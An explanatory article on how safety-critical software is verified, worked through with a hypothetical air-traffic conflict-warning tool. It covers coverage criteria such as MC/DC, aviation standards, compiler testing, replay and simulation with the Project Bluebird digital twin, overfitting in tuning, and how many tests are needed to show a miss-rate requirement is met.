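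CrowdStrike also released the new file without first testing it in the program that would read it or sending it to a small group of customers. Either step would very probably have exposed the fault. It has since added both, along with the missing checks on the number of fields.

### The wrong data, handled perfectly

Suppose the conflict-warning tool now handles every message correctly. One aircraft is descending towards another, but the controller has already told its pilot to level off at a safe height above the other aircraft. The radar messages don't include that instruction, so the tool assumes the descent will continue and gives a false warning, even though every number it used was right. Keane and colleagues require both radar data and controllers' instructions for their replica, because the radar data alone can't explain why an aircraft changes course or height.

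They also caution against relying on a source's reputation. Most of their data come from air traffic systems that have already passed some form of assurance. That gives limited confidence that the data are intact, but it doesn't show that they are complete or useful for a new purpose. Similarly, a perfect transfer of COVID-19 records would still have given contact tracers data only on people who had taken a test.

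Data prepared carefully for one purpose can be unsuitable for another. Keane and colleagues want to leave military, police and emergency aircraft out of their data, which makes sense for a replica of ordinary civil traffic. If the buyers of the conflict-warning tool borrowed those files, the checksums, counts and formats could all be correct, but the tool would never have been run on data from a fast military jet. To notice the gap, someone has to know which aircraft fly in the airspace where controllers will use the tool.

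## How is a program shown to do what was specified?

Given correct positions, altitudes and times, the conflict-warning tool must still do the specified calculation. Engineers check this with several methods, because each misses mistakes that another can catch.

### Tracing the specification

Engineers number the items in the specification, then record which part of the program carries out each item and which tests exercise it. NASA's *Testing Analysis*, part of the agency's software engineering handbook, asks for at least one test for each requirement and expects many requirements to need several. A few rows for the conflict-warning tool might look like this:

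| Specification item | Part of the program | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the distance flown by the time between reports | Speed calculation | Reports 6 and 12 seconds apart |
| 2. Warn only if both distances are too small at the same moment | Path comparison | Head-on pair, slow descent |
| 3. Tell the controller when an aircraft has no altitude | Display | None |
| None | Filter that ignores anything slower than 60 knots | None |

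Nobody has tested item 3, so nobody knows whether the program meets it. The last row contains code that no item requires. A programmer may have added the filter to remove birds from the radar picture, but it would also hide a hovering helicopter. Somebody has to delete the filter or add it to the specification, where other people can object to it.

Wallace and colleagues recommend planning the tests while writing the requirements, because the planning often reveals mistakes in them. To plan a test for a missing altitude, for example, someone has to ask what the tool should do in that case.

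### Reading the program

In a review, someone other than the programmer compares the code with the specification. A reviewer who sees that a line skips pairs with zero relative velocity knows the line is wrong for all such pairs, whereas a tester has to think of trying one. NASA also wants an independent party to do the testing, because developers are often too familiar with their own code to see its errors.

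Reviewers get tired, so engineers also use static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. The tool can search for mistakes such as dividing by a number that might be zero, or trying to read past the end of a list, which is what crashed computers in the CrowdStrike outage. NASA lists using a variable before it has a value among the most typical coding errors, and notes that unit tests often miss this error unless someone designs them to find it. Some analysers report every possible error of a given kind, along with many that can't happen. Others give fewer false alarms but miss some real errors. No analyser can check that the code uses the correct limit of 5 nautical miles unless somebody states that limit in a form the tool can use.

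### Unit, integration and regression tests

Unit tests check one small part of a program, such as the speed calculation. Integration tests check several parts together. If the speed calculation returns nautical miles per minute and the path comparison uses knots, both can pass their unit tests but fail when combined. System tests run the whole tool, including under difficult conditions such as heavy traffic. NASA advises engineers to start with the smallest parts because faults are easier to locate there.

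After a change, engineers repeat earlier tests, called regression tests, to check that everything that used to work still does. For safety-critical software, NASA wants engineers to rerun the regression tests for all the safety-critical areas, not just the area they changed. The cause of a new failure may also lie outside the program. In NASA's example, a program handles a memory error correctly until an operating system update changes how the error is reported. The program then crashes when the error occurs, and only a test that deliberately causes the error would have revealed the problem in advance.

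Because the conflict-warning tool is deterministic, engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same month of traffic and try to explain every difference in the warnings. But this comparison uses the old version as the standard, so it can't reveal a mistake that both versions share.

### Testing at the boundaries

Programmers often make mistakes at the exact point where the correct answer changes. Two aircraft at the same altitude, closing head-on at 960 knots, cover 16 nautical miles a minute between them. From 37 nautical miles apart, they reach 5 nautical miles in exactly two minutes. The specification requires a warning only if the distance falls *below* 5 nautical miles, which gives three useful tests:

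| Starting distance | Distance after 120 seconds | Correct result | Example of a mistake the test catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.99 nautical miles | 4.99 nautical miles | Warning | The program stops projecting at 119 seconds |
| 37.00 nautical miles | 5.00 nautical miles | No warning | The programmer wrote "≤" instead of "<" |
| 37.01 nautical miles | 5.01 nautical miles | No warning | The program projects to 121 seconds |

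A test from 30 nautical miles would pass despite any of these mistakes. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so in the middle test a sound program might calculate 4.9999999 instead of 5 and give a warning. The specification should therefore state how much rounding error is acceptable, and the other two tests should lie beyond that margin.

The vertical limit should be tested in the same way. Controllers routinely keep one aircraft exactly 1,000 feet above another, which is a permitted distance. If the programmer writes "≤" instead of "<", the tool will frequently give false warnings. The tool receives altitudes in steps of 25 feet, so the tests should use gaps of 975, 1,000 and 1,025 feet.

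Other boundaries depend on both limits together. In the earlier example, two aircraft start 25 nautical miles apart, with one 2,000 feet higher and descending. They are too close horizontally between 75 and 112.5 seconds from now. If the higher aircraft descends at 540 feet a minute, it comes within 1,000 feet vertically of the other after 111.1 seconds, so the tool must warn. At 530 feet a minute this takes 113.2 seconds, so the tool must not warn.

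The faster descent would reveal the flaw in a program that checks the projected positions only every six seconds. The program would miss the conflict because it falls between two checks: at 108 seconds the aircraft are still more than 1,000 feet apart vertically, and by 114 seconds they are more than 5 nautical miles apart again.

### How much of the code do the tests reach?

Coverage tools record which parts of the code run during tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) compares several measures of coverage for aviation software. To see how the measures differ, suppose that controllers can now suppress warnings about a pair of aircraft they are already watching. The rule becomes "warn if horizontally close and vertically close and not suppressed".

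Statement coverage requires every statement in the program to run at least once. For this rule, one test with a close pair and no suppression is enough, because it makes the program reach the statement that gives the warning. Decision coverage requires the whole rule to come out both true and false, so the tester adds a pair that is far apart in both directions. But if the programmer had typed "or" instead of the first "and", both tests would still pass.

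Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result on its own. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Horizontally close | Vertically close | Suppressed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Warning |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No warning |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No warning |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No warning |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and each time the result changes. Test 2 exposes the mistaken "or", because the faulty program gives a warning when it should not.

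Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests. A rule with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for all combinations. Hayhurst and colleagues report that four-fifths of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne units had only one condition, but two expressions had at least 36. With 36 independent conditions, testing all combinations would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

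Even testing every combination of conditions requires far fewer tests than trying every possible input. Trying every input to a program that takes just two 32-bit numbers would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

A program can be wrong even with full coverage. If the programmer forgets that both distances must be too small at the same moment, all four MC/DC tests can pass, but the tool will still give a false warning for the slow descent.

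Hayhurst and colleagues therefore want testers to write tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. If some code hasn't run, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary. Testers who write tests from the code instead tend to accept whatever the program produces as the right answer. They also can't find out that the programmer forgot a requirement, because there is no code for that requirement.

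### How the standards scale the work

Standards require more checking when a failure could cause more harm. DO-178C (2011), the standard for airborne software, has five levels. Its main coverage rules are unchanged from its predecessor, DO-178B, which Hayhurst and colleagues describe.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
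| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None, but tests must cover the high-level requirements |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Level A also requires extra checks if the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, adds instructions that engineers can't trace back to the code. The conflict-warning tool runs on the ground, so a related standard for ground systems, DO-278A, would apply instead of DO-178C.

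IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, and several industries have their own versions of it. It has four safety integrity levels, with higher levels for systems that have to reduce a risk more. The standard highly recommends full statement coverage from level 2 upwards, full decision coverage from level 3 and full MC/DC at level 4. A team has to justify leaving out a highly recommended technique. The levels also set target failure rates, and the strictest are far too low to confirm by testing alone.

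Shaw considers both the consequences of failure and how likely a person is to notice a problem and intervene. A controller watching the radar might spot a conflict that the tool missed. If the tool sent instructions directly to aircraft, its engineers would need stronger evidence that the same calculation was correct.

The strictest checks are expensive. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports an industry survey in which many aviation developers said that MC/DC was difficult to achieve and exorbitantly expensive. The cost is harder to accept because high coverage does not reliably mean that the tests are good.

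### Does high coverage mean good tests?

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They created 31,000 test suites by choosing at random from the developers' tests. They measured each suite's effectiveness with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program, such as reversing a condition, and counts how many of the altered versions (mutants) the tests detect.

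Suites with higher coverage usually detected more mutants, but they also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the link between coverage and detection always weakened. They measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the type of coverage.

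Stricter types of coverage were hardly more informative than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that aviation's MC/DC rule may therefore increase costs without necessarily improving quality. Their evidence seems weak, because their suites rarely reached very high coverage. The most critical aviation software must reach 100%, and some earlier studies found a benefit only at very high levels. They also excluded every mutant that the developers' full suite had missed, 35% of them in one program. Of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed, eight found some link between coverage and effectiveness that didn't depend on suite size.

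Developers usually have only one test suite and want to know whether it is good. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), Gopinath and colleagues compared suites from many open-source projects and found that statement coverage best predicted how many mutants a suite would detect.

Studies of real bugs are less encouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study by Kochhar and colleagues of 100 open-source Java projects, which found no significant link between coverage and the number of bugs after release. The study did find fewer bugs where coverage was high relative to the program's complexity, but this could mean only that complex programs have more bugs. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) reports a link in 680 data points, but statement coverage explained only 2.9% of the variation in defects, and branch coverage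 3.6%. Such comparisons can also hide a real benefit, since developers may write more tests for the code that causes the most problems.

What the tests are based on also matters. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), 11 large language models wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, coverage helped distinguish those that wrote better tests from those that wrote worse ones. When they worked from the buggy code, coverage no longer did so reliably. A likely reason is that a test based on faulty code can run every line and still assert that the faulty behaviour is correct.

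Low coverage is still a good reason to write more tests, because tests can't find a fault in code they never run. But high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are good, especially if the team wrote them just to raise coverage.

### Formal proof

Engineers can use a formal proof to show that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas a test checks only one. They write the specification in mathematics and deduce that the program meets it, usually using software to check each step.

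Part of a proof for the conflict-warning tool can be done by hand. With *x* and *v* as the relative horizontal position and velocity, two aircraft are horizontally too close at time *t* when

|*v*|²*t*² + 2(*x*·*v*)*t* + |*x*|² < 25.

Here *x*·*v* means the product of the eastward parts of *x* and *v* plus the product of their northward parts. If *v* isn't zero, the left side makes a U-shaped curve when plotted against time, so the aircraft are too close only between the two times when it equals 25:

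*t* = (−*x*·*v* ± √((*x*·*v*)² − |*v*|²(|*x*|² − 25))) / |*v*|².

If the number under the square root is zero or negative, they never come too close. For the head-on pair that starts 25 nautical miles apart, *x* is 25 and *v* is −16 nautical miles a minute. The formula gives (400 ± 80)/256, or 1.25 and 1.875 minutes, which are the 75 and 112.5 seconds calculated earlier.

The vertical limit also gives a single unbroken period. The tool should warn if the two periods overlap within the next two minutes. To test this, the program takes the later of the two start times, or the present if both have passed. It then takes the earlier of the two end times, or two minutes from now if that comes first. The periods overlap within the two minutes exactly when the first time comes before the second. This argument holds for any positions and velocities for which both periods exist.

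Because the formula divides by |*v*|², nobody can complete the proof until the program handles pairs with zero relative velocity separately.

This proof also treats all numbers as exact, so engineers need a further argument about rounding. They have to assume that the compiler and processor work correctly, too. They have proved only that the program matches the specification, so the tool can still miss a conflict if an aircraft turns.

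### Testing the compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested whether compilers can be trusted. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in C, a language used in many safety-critical systems. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard leaves behaviour undefined or unspecified in 243 kinds of situation, so Csmith must write programs that don't depend on any of them.

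Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs to 11 groups of compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others wrongly without any warning. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, translated a comparison so that 1 was treated as greater than 255. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reported bugs their highest priority.

The comparison could fail if several compilers made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, although Knight and Leveson had found many shared errors in an earlier experiment with separately written programs. Tools that check programs can also have bugs. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) describes how using Csmith to test Frama-C, which analyses C programs, revealed bugs in both.

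Csmith gives another reason to be cautious about coverage. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs to GCC's own tests, line coverage rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%, and branch coverage from 46.26% to 47.11%. Yet Csmith had found many bugs that the existing tests missed. The team believe this was partly because it combined features of C in unusual ways.

One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had formally proved much of it correct. Csmith found six wrong translations caused by the part that first processes the C code, which the proof didn't cover. It also found two bugs in the code generated for PowerPC processors. The developers' formal description of the processor had left out a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert generated oversized numbers, which the next program in the chain rejected.

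The developers then extended the proof, partly in response to these reports. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time. All the others had bugs in the middle stage, which rearranges code to make it run faster, but Csmith found none in CompCert's.

This is good evidence that formal proof can prevent bugs that ordinary testing misses. But Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, the usual way for computers to store fractions. The conflict-warning tool would probably use them for almost every calculation, so its engineers would need separate evidence that their compiler handles them correctly.

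## How can historic and simulated data stand in for real operation?

Engineers use substitutes for real operation to test whether the conflict-warning tool misses fewer than 1% of conflicts, because they can't let controllers rely on it and count the near misses. In a replay, they run the tool on recorded traffic. In a simulation, another program generates the traffic and moves the aircraft. In live shadow running, the tool receives current radar data, but controllers don't see its warnings.

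| Method | Real traffic? | Can anyone react to a warning? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes, from the past | No | Repeatable tests on large amounts of traffic |
| Simulation | No | Yes, if people or programs play controllers and pilots | Rare and dangerous situations |
| Live shadow running | Yes, from today | No | Late messages, faulty radars and current traffic patterns |

### The operational profile

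A test result applies to real operation only if the test contains a similar mix of situations. The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, defines it as a probability for every possible input.

Suppose the tool misses 0.2% of conflicts between aircraft flying straight and 4% of conflicts in which an aircraft is turning. The testers use traffic from high altitudes, where turns are rare, but the buyers control traffic near airports.

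| Traffic | Conflicts in straight flight | Conflicts with a turn | Conflicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 95% | 5% | 0.39% |
| Real operation | 70% | 30% | 1.34% |

The tool passes the test easily and then exceeds its 1% limit in use, although the program is the same and the testers counted correctly. If the testers know the real mix, they can correct the result by weighting the two miss rates to match it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows this kind of correction for an invented image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The classifier scores 94% on a test set of mostly cats and 86% on one of mostly dogs, but 90.7% on the mix that Wiesbrock assumes for Germany.

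Weighting helps only if the groups are right. If the turns in the test are gentle and real aircraft turn sharply, the 4% is wrong too. Testers also need to know which features occur together. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a hospital where 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant. A test generator that picks sex and pregnancy separately will make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men. A traffic generator that picks aircraft types and altitudes separately will likewise put helicopters at 35,000 feet.

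Each control centre has its own profile. An average over many centres may help a supplier predict the total number of failures, but one centre can't use it to judge whether the tool is safe there. Engineers should also leave the hand-picked boundary tests out of the miss rate, because they chose those cases for difficulty, not frequency. Strigini and Littlewood allow a cautious exception, in which engineers count only the hand-picked tests that fail.

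It is hard to say how much a slightly wrong profile matters. Some researchers claim that the usual mistakes have little effect, but Strigini and Littlewood thought there was too little experience to know this in advance. They recommended recording what happens in operation and comparing it with the profile used in testing.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Real tools of this kind are called short-term conflict alerts. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European body for air traffic research, they warn up to two minutes ahead and must limit false alerts without missing real conflicts. SESAR's *Operational evaluation of industrial STCA prototype for TMA specific operations* describes a test in which evaluators replayed radar recordings from Lyon through a prototype at high speed and compared its alerts with those of the tool already in use there.

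Recordings contain the turns, radar errors and mix of aircraft found in real operation. Engineers can investigate every case where the old and new tools disagree, but if the new one is supposed to be better, somebody still has to decide which was right.

Recorded traffic is mainly short of conflicts, because controllers prevent nearly all of them. Strigini and Littlewood describe the same problem for a safety system that shuts down an industrial plant. If the plant has needed a shutdown only ten times, its records contain ten realistic test cases, however many years they cover.

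Testers can collect incidents from several places. EUROCONTROL's *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert* (2010) used incident data from French, Swiss and German air traffic providers and added incidents from public sources in five more countries. But these countries' warning tools differed, and published incidents are unlikely to be a random sample.

Testers can also alter recordings. If two aircraft passed the same point four minutes apart at the same altitude, delaying the earlier track by four minutes creates a conflict that still contains real radar errors. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses a similar method to test a program that monitors whether controllers and pilots follow spoken procedures. The researchers take a real event and, for example, delete a required response or make it half a second late,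 so they know what the program should report. Altered recordings can show how well a tool handles each kind of conflict, but not how common each kind is, because the testers chose how many of each to include.

The tool's requirement also covers conflicts that would have happened if nobody had intervened, and these are hard to check against a recording. Suppose a controller turned an aircraft away from another three minutes before they would have met. The recording contains only the path after the turn, so the testers have to predict the path without it. If they project the aircraft straight ahead, they are checking the tool against its own calculation, and it will almost always seem right. They need a separate prediction, perhaps based on the flight plan and the controller's earlier instructions.

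If the new tool warns about a pair of aircraft during a replay, both carry on as they did on the day, so the test can't show whether a controller would have responded in time or would have turned one of them towards a third. The tool might also change the traffic itself. Controllers who trust it may let aircraft get closer before acting, and then the old recordings contain too few close pairs to represent the new traffic. The problem is worse for a program that gives instructions, because after its first new instruction the recording no longer shows how the traffic would have moved.

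Live shadow running doesn't solve this, but it tests the tool on data as they arrive. Keane and colleagues, who are preparing a live trial of their airspace replica, expect live data to differ from historical data in several ways. For example, the formats differ, and the replica has to use weather forecasts instead of the more accurate estimates available later. They propose comparing the live values with historical data for the same period, and warning users when the traffic falls outside the range the replica was designed for. But shadow running finds missed conflicts slowly, because engineers have to wait for conflicts to occur.

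### Tuning on the same history

The SESAR Joint Undertaking says that conflict alerts need specific tuning, especially near airports, where aircraft turn, climb and descend more often. Engineers might change a setting, replay a month of traffic, and keep the change if the results improve. After many rounds, the tool may suit that month better than any other. For example, a military exercise might have diverted traffic over one waypoint and caused a cluster of false warnings. A rule that suppresses warnings near that waypoint would improve the results, but it could also suppress a warning about a real conflict the following month.

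Finance researchers call a test of a trading strategy on past market data a backtest. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) point out that a computer can easily try thousands or even billions of versions of a strategy, and that the version that does best on past data often does very badly on new data, a problem known as backtest overfitting.

*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) gives a simple example. Suppose a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of producing an impressive result by luck. If someone tries ten such strategies, the chance that at least one looks impressive is

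1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If ten inadequate versions of the conflict-warning tool each had a 5% chance of passing and their results were unrelated, the same calculation would give about a 40% chance that at least one passes. In practice, versions of one tool share most of their mistakes, so the chance would be lower, but probably still well above 5%.

*How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) models a process similar to tuning, in which a researcher keeps modifying one strategy and retains only the changes that improve its past results. More data would help separate skill from luck, but there may not be enough. A strategy whose average yearly return is half its typical yearly fluctuation needs 43 years of data before anyone can be 99.9% confident that its profits aren't noise, according to the paper. Many backtests cover two decades at most.

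Overfitting can make choosing a trading strategy by its results on old data worse than picking one at random. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes one definition of overfitting, under which the strategy that ranks best on the old data should be expected to rank below average on new data.

Buyers can't judge this risk unless they know how many versions somebody tried, and *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) says that financial analysts rarely report the number. The developers of the conflict-warning tool should therefore list every version they replay. They should also set aside traffic from other months and run only the final version on it. If that version fails and they adjust it, the reserved traffic has become part of the tuning data, and they need new traffic for the next test.

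Overfitting is probably a smaller danger for the conflict-warning tool than for a trading strategy, because the tool does a geometric calculation with a few fixed limits, while traders look for faint patterns in noisy prices. The danger grows with each local exception engineers add to the tool.

The replay software can also distort results. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that the same trading strategy can perform differently in different backtesting programs, even if it passes every statistical correction for overfitting. A replay program for radar data might deliver every message on time and so hide the tool's problems with late messages.

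### Checking the simulator

A simulator combines physical laws with random values for things like the wind. Engineers can use it to create conflicts between aircraft without endangering anyone, and to test a tool before a control centre has installed it. They can also check the tool's warnings exactly, because the simulator holds the true position of every aircraft.

But the tests can't expose a mistaken assumption built into both the simulator and the tool, which Strigini and Littlewood consider the worst case. Suppose the programmers of both assumed that aircraft almost never turn. The tool would then catch nearly every simulated conflict, and the testers would learn nothing about its main weakness.

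Engineers compare simulated traffic with recordings they didn't use to build the simulator. Checking that the simulator produces the distribution of speeds its programmers intended isn't enough, because that distribution may be wrong.

### Project Bluebird's digital twin

The airspace replica from earlier sections is a good example. It is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The replica draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The team call it a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system that they can update with data from the original.

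The twin combines replay with simulation. A user chooses one or more sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers manage. Each aircraft follows its recorded path until it comes under the control of a chosen sector. The twin then simulates it until it leaves the airspace, so it can respond to new instructions. A test can therefore start with real traffic and then diverge from what was recorded.

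The simulation builds on the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), the industry's standard model, which uses an energy equation to calculate a single climb or descent for each type of aircraft. Real descents vary with the aircraft's weight, the airline's procedures and the pilot's choices. The simulation therefore adjusts BADA's values for speed, thrust and drag by random amounts learned from recorded flights, and keeps the energy equation so that the results stay physically plausible.

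To check that the simulated descents vary as real ones do, the team used two measures to compare them with recorded flights held back from training. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which here give the share of aircraft that have finished descending by each moment. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the times in one set would have to shift to match those in the other.

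Suppose three real descents take 10, 12 and 14 minutes, and three simulated ones take 10, 12 and 17. After 14 minutes, all the real descents but only two-thirds of the simulated ones have finished, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.33. To match the real set, the slowest simulated descent would have to be three minutes shorter. Averaged over the three flights, that gives a Wasserstein distance of one minute. If the slowest simulated descent took 20 minutes instead of 17, the Wasserstein distance would double but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would stay the same.

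*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* compares how long real and simulated Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace, take to reach the bottom of their descent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.158, which means the shares of real and simulated aircraft that have reached the bottom by any given time differ by at most about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is 31.8 seconds, which is the average difference between real and simulated times when they are matched as closely as possible.

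Whether that is good enough depends on the use. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft descends nearly 800 feet in 31.8 seconds, a large difference for a tool with a 1,000-foot limit. But this difference builds up over a whole descent, and the tool predicts only two minutes ahead. Its engineers would need a comparison over two minutes. They would also need one for pairs of aircraft, because a simulator can reproduce single descents well and still produce too few conflicts.

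The team also compared the twin with BADA. They switched off the random variation, started both models from the recorded positions, routes and instructions, and measured how far each departed from the real flights. For descending 737-800s in the week from 1 July 2019, the average errors were:

| Quantity | Digital twin | BADA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.77 knots | 22.95 knots | 27% |
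| Rate of descent | 566 feet a minute | 1,009 feet a minute | 44% |

This is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet a minute would exceed 1,100 feet if it lasted two minutes in the same direction. The comparison may also favour the twin. Keane and colleagues say the training data is from July to September 2019, which includes the test week, so the model may have learned from some of the flights it was tested on. BADA uses reference figures for each aircraft type, not local traffic. A test on data from another year would be more convincing.

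A third comparison used the 31 practice exercises from NATS's course for trainee controllers. Trainees had run each exercise 32 times on the college's simulator. The team started the twin from the same positions, gave the same instructions at the same times, and measured the distance between matching aircraft every six seconds. Instructors suggested that average errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically would hardly affect the conflicts in the exercises. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well within both limits.

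These limits are half the minimum separation, so two aircraft each 2.5 nautical miles out of place could appear 5 nautical miles closer than they should. An average can also hide a large error at a critical moment. Keane and colleagues propose a stricter check that takes the largest error along each path and identifies aircraft that repeatedly exceed a limit.

### The twin's assurance case

Keane and colleagues divide the four arguments described earlier into 11 main claims about the twin. The comparison of descents belongs to this branch of their assurance case:

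| Element | Content in this branch |
|---|---|
| Goal | The twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses |
| Context | The main use is training and testing AI agents |
| Line of argument | The predicted flight paths are accurate and realistic |
| Claim | Simulated 737-800 descents vary as real ones do |
| Evidence | The two statistical distances |
| Assumption | These distances are suitable measures |
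| Justification | One measures the largest gap, while the other responds more to extreme cases |

Writing down the assumption and its justification lets critics challenge them directly. The team also list things the twin can't yet represent, such as holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait. The twin treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. Comparing ordinary descents would not reveal these gaps.

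The case is unfinished, and Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin has been assured for its intended use. For live operations, they would want stricter thresholds, a search for ways the twin can fail, and attention to extreme errors instead of averages.

### Who decides what is close enough?

The team and its advisers chose the thresholds, on very different grounds:

| Comparison | Threshold | Grounds |
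|---|---|---|
| Average predictions against recorded flights | Better than BADA | BADA is the industry standard |
| Variation in descents | None fixed | The distributions should look similar, and newer versions should do better |
| Training exercises | 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet | Instructors' judgement of the effect on conflicts |
| Basic traffic scenarios written by large language models | 100% match with the request | The team consider this necessary and achievable |

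Beating BADA shows that the twin is an improvement, but not that it is accurate enough. The 100% rule is strict, but a scenario can match a request perfectly and still look nothing like real traffic. The team therefore also plan to compare such scenarios with real data. The instructors' limits seem the best justified, because they depend on how an error would affect the exercise.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* found no detailed published standards for digital twins or machine-learning models in air traffic management. The team hope that regulators will eventually set limits for the statistical distances, but admit that these distances are hard to interpret.

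Strigini and Littlewood advise customers and suppliers to agree on the operational profile and the acceptance rules before testing begins. For the conflict-warning tool, they should also agree on how far its results in simulation may differ from its results on recorded traffic. Engineers could run the tool on a set of recorded conflicts and on a simulation of the same traffic. If it missed 0.9% of the recorded conflicts but only 0.6% of the simulated ones, the simulated conflicts would be too easy to detect. A later miss rate of 0.8% in simulation might then mean 1.2% in operation, which is over the limit for missed conflicts.

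## How much testing shows that a performance requirement is met?

The conflict-warning tool is allowed to miss at most 1% of real conflicts. Suppose testers run it on 100 conflicts that resemble those in operation, and it warns about every one. A tool that misses 2% of conflicts would have a 13% chance of doing the same, so the testers need enough conflicts to make such a lucky result unlikely.

### Tests without a miss

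If the tool's true miss rate is *p* and the conflicts are independent of each other, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers choose a confidence level *C*, such as 95%, and want a tool that is only just at the limit to pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of conflicts they need. (The inequality reverses because ln(1 − *p*) is negative.)

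*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the tool must catch 299 conflicts without a miss.

The 95% means that a tool with a miss rate above 1% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a tool that has passed has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, since a supplier might submit only bad tools, and then every tool that passed would be bad.

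To get a probability about the tool itself, testers need Bayesian statistics. They state how likely each miss rate seemed before the test, then update those beliefs with the results. If they begin by treating every rate as equally likely, the required number of tests hardly changes. For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence, the formula above gives 4,603 tests without a failure, and Strigini and Littlewood get 4,602 with the Bayesian method.

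The same formula works for any system that has to act on separate occasions, which engineers call demands. A reactor's emergency shutdown system, for example, faces a demand each time the reactor becomes unsafe. For a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*), so testers need at least −ln(1 − *C*) / *λ* hours of testing without a failure.

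| Limit | Confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 conflicts | 95% | 299 conflicts |
| 1 in 100 conflicts | 99% | 459 conflicts |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 99% | 46,050 demands |
| 1 in a billion hours | 95% | About 3 billion hours |

Raising the confidence level takes fairly little extra testing, but a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as much. Three billion hours is more than 340,000 years.

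### Allowing some misses

A test that allows no misses often rejects good tools. If the tool's true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of catching 299 conflicts in a row. The buyers can allow a few misses if they also demand more conflicts. With one miss allowed, *n* must be large enough that a tool at the limit rarely has zero or one miss:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*.

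For the 1% limit at 95% confidence, the smallest such *n* is 473. The table also shows how often good tools would pass.

| Misses allowed | Conflicts needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

A supplier who wants to pass therefore needs a tool that is much better than the limit, or a great many conflicts.

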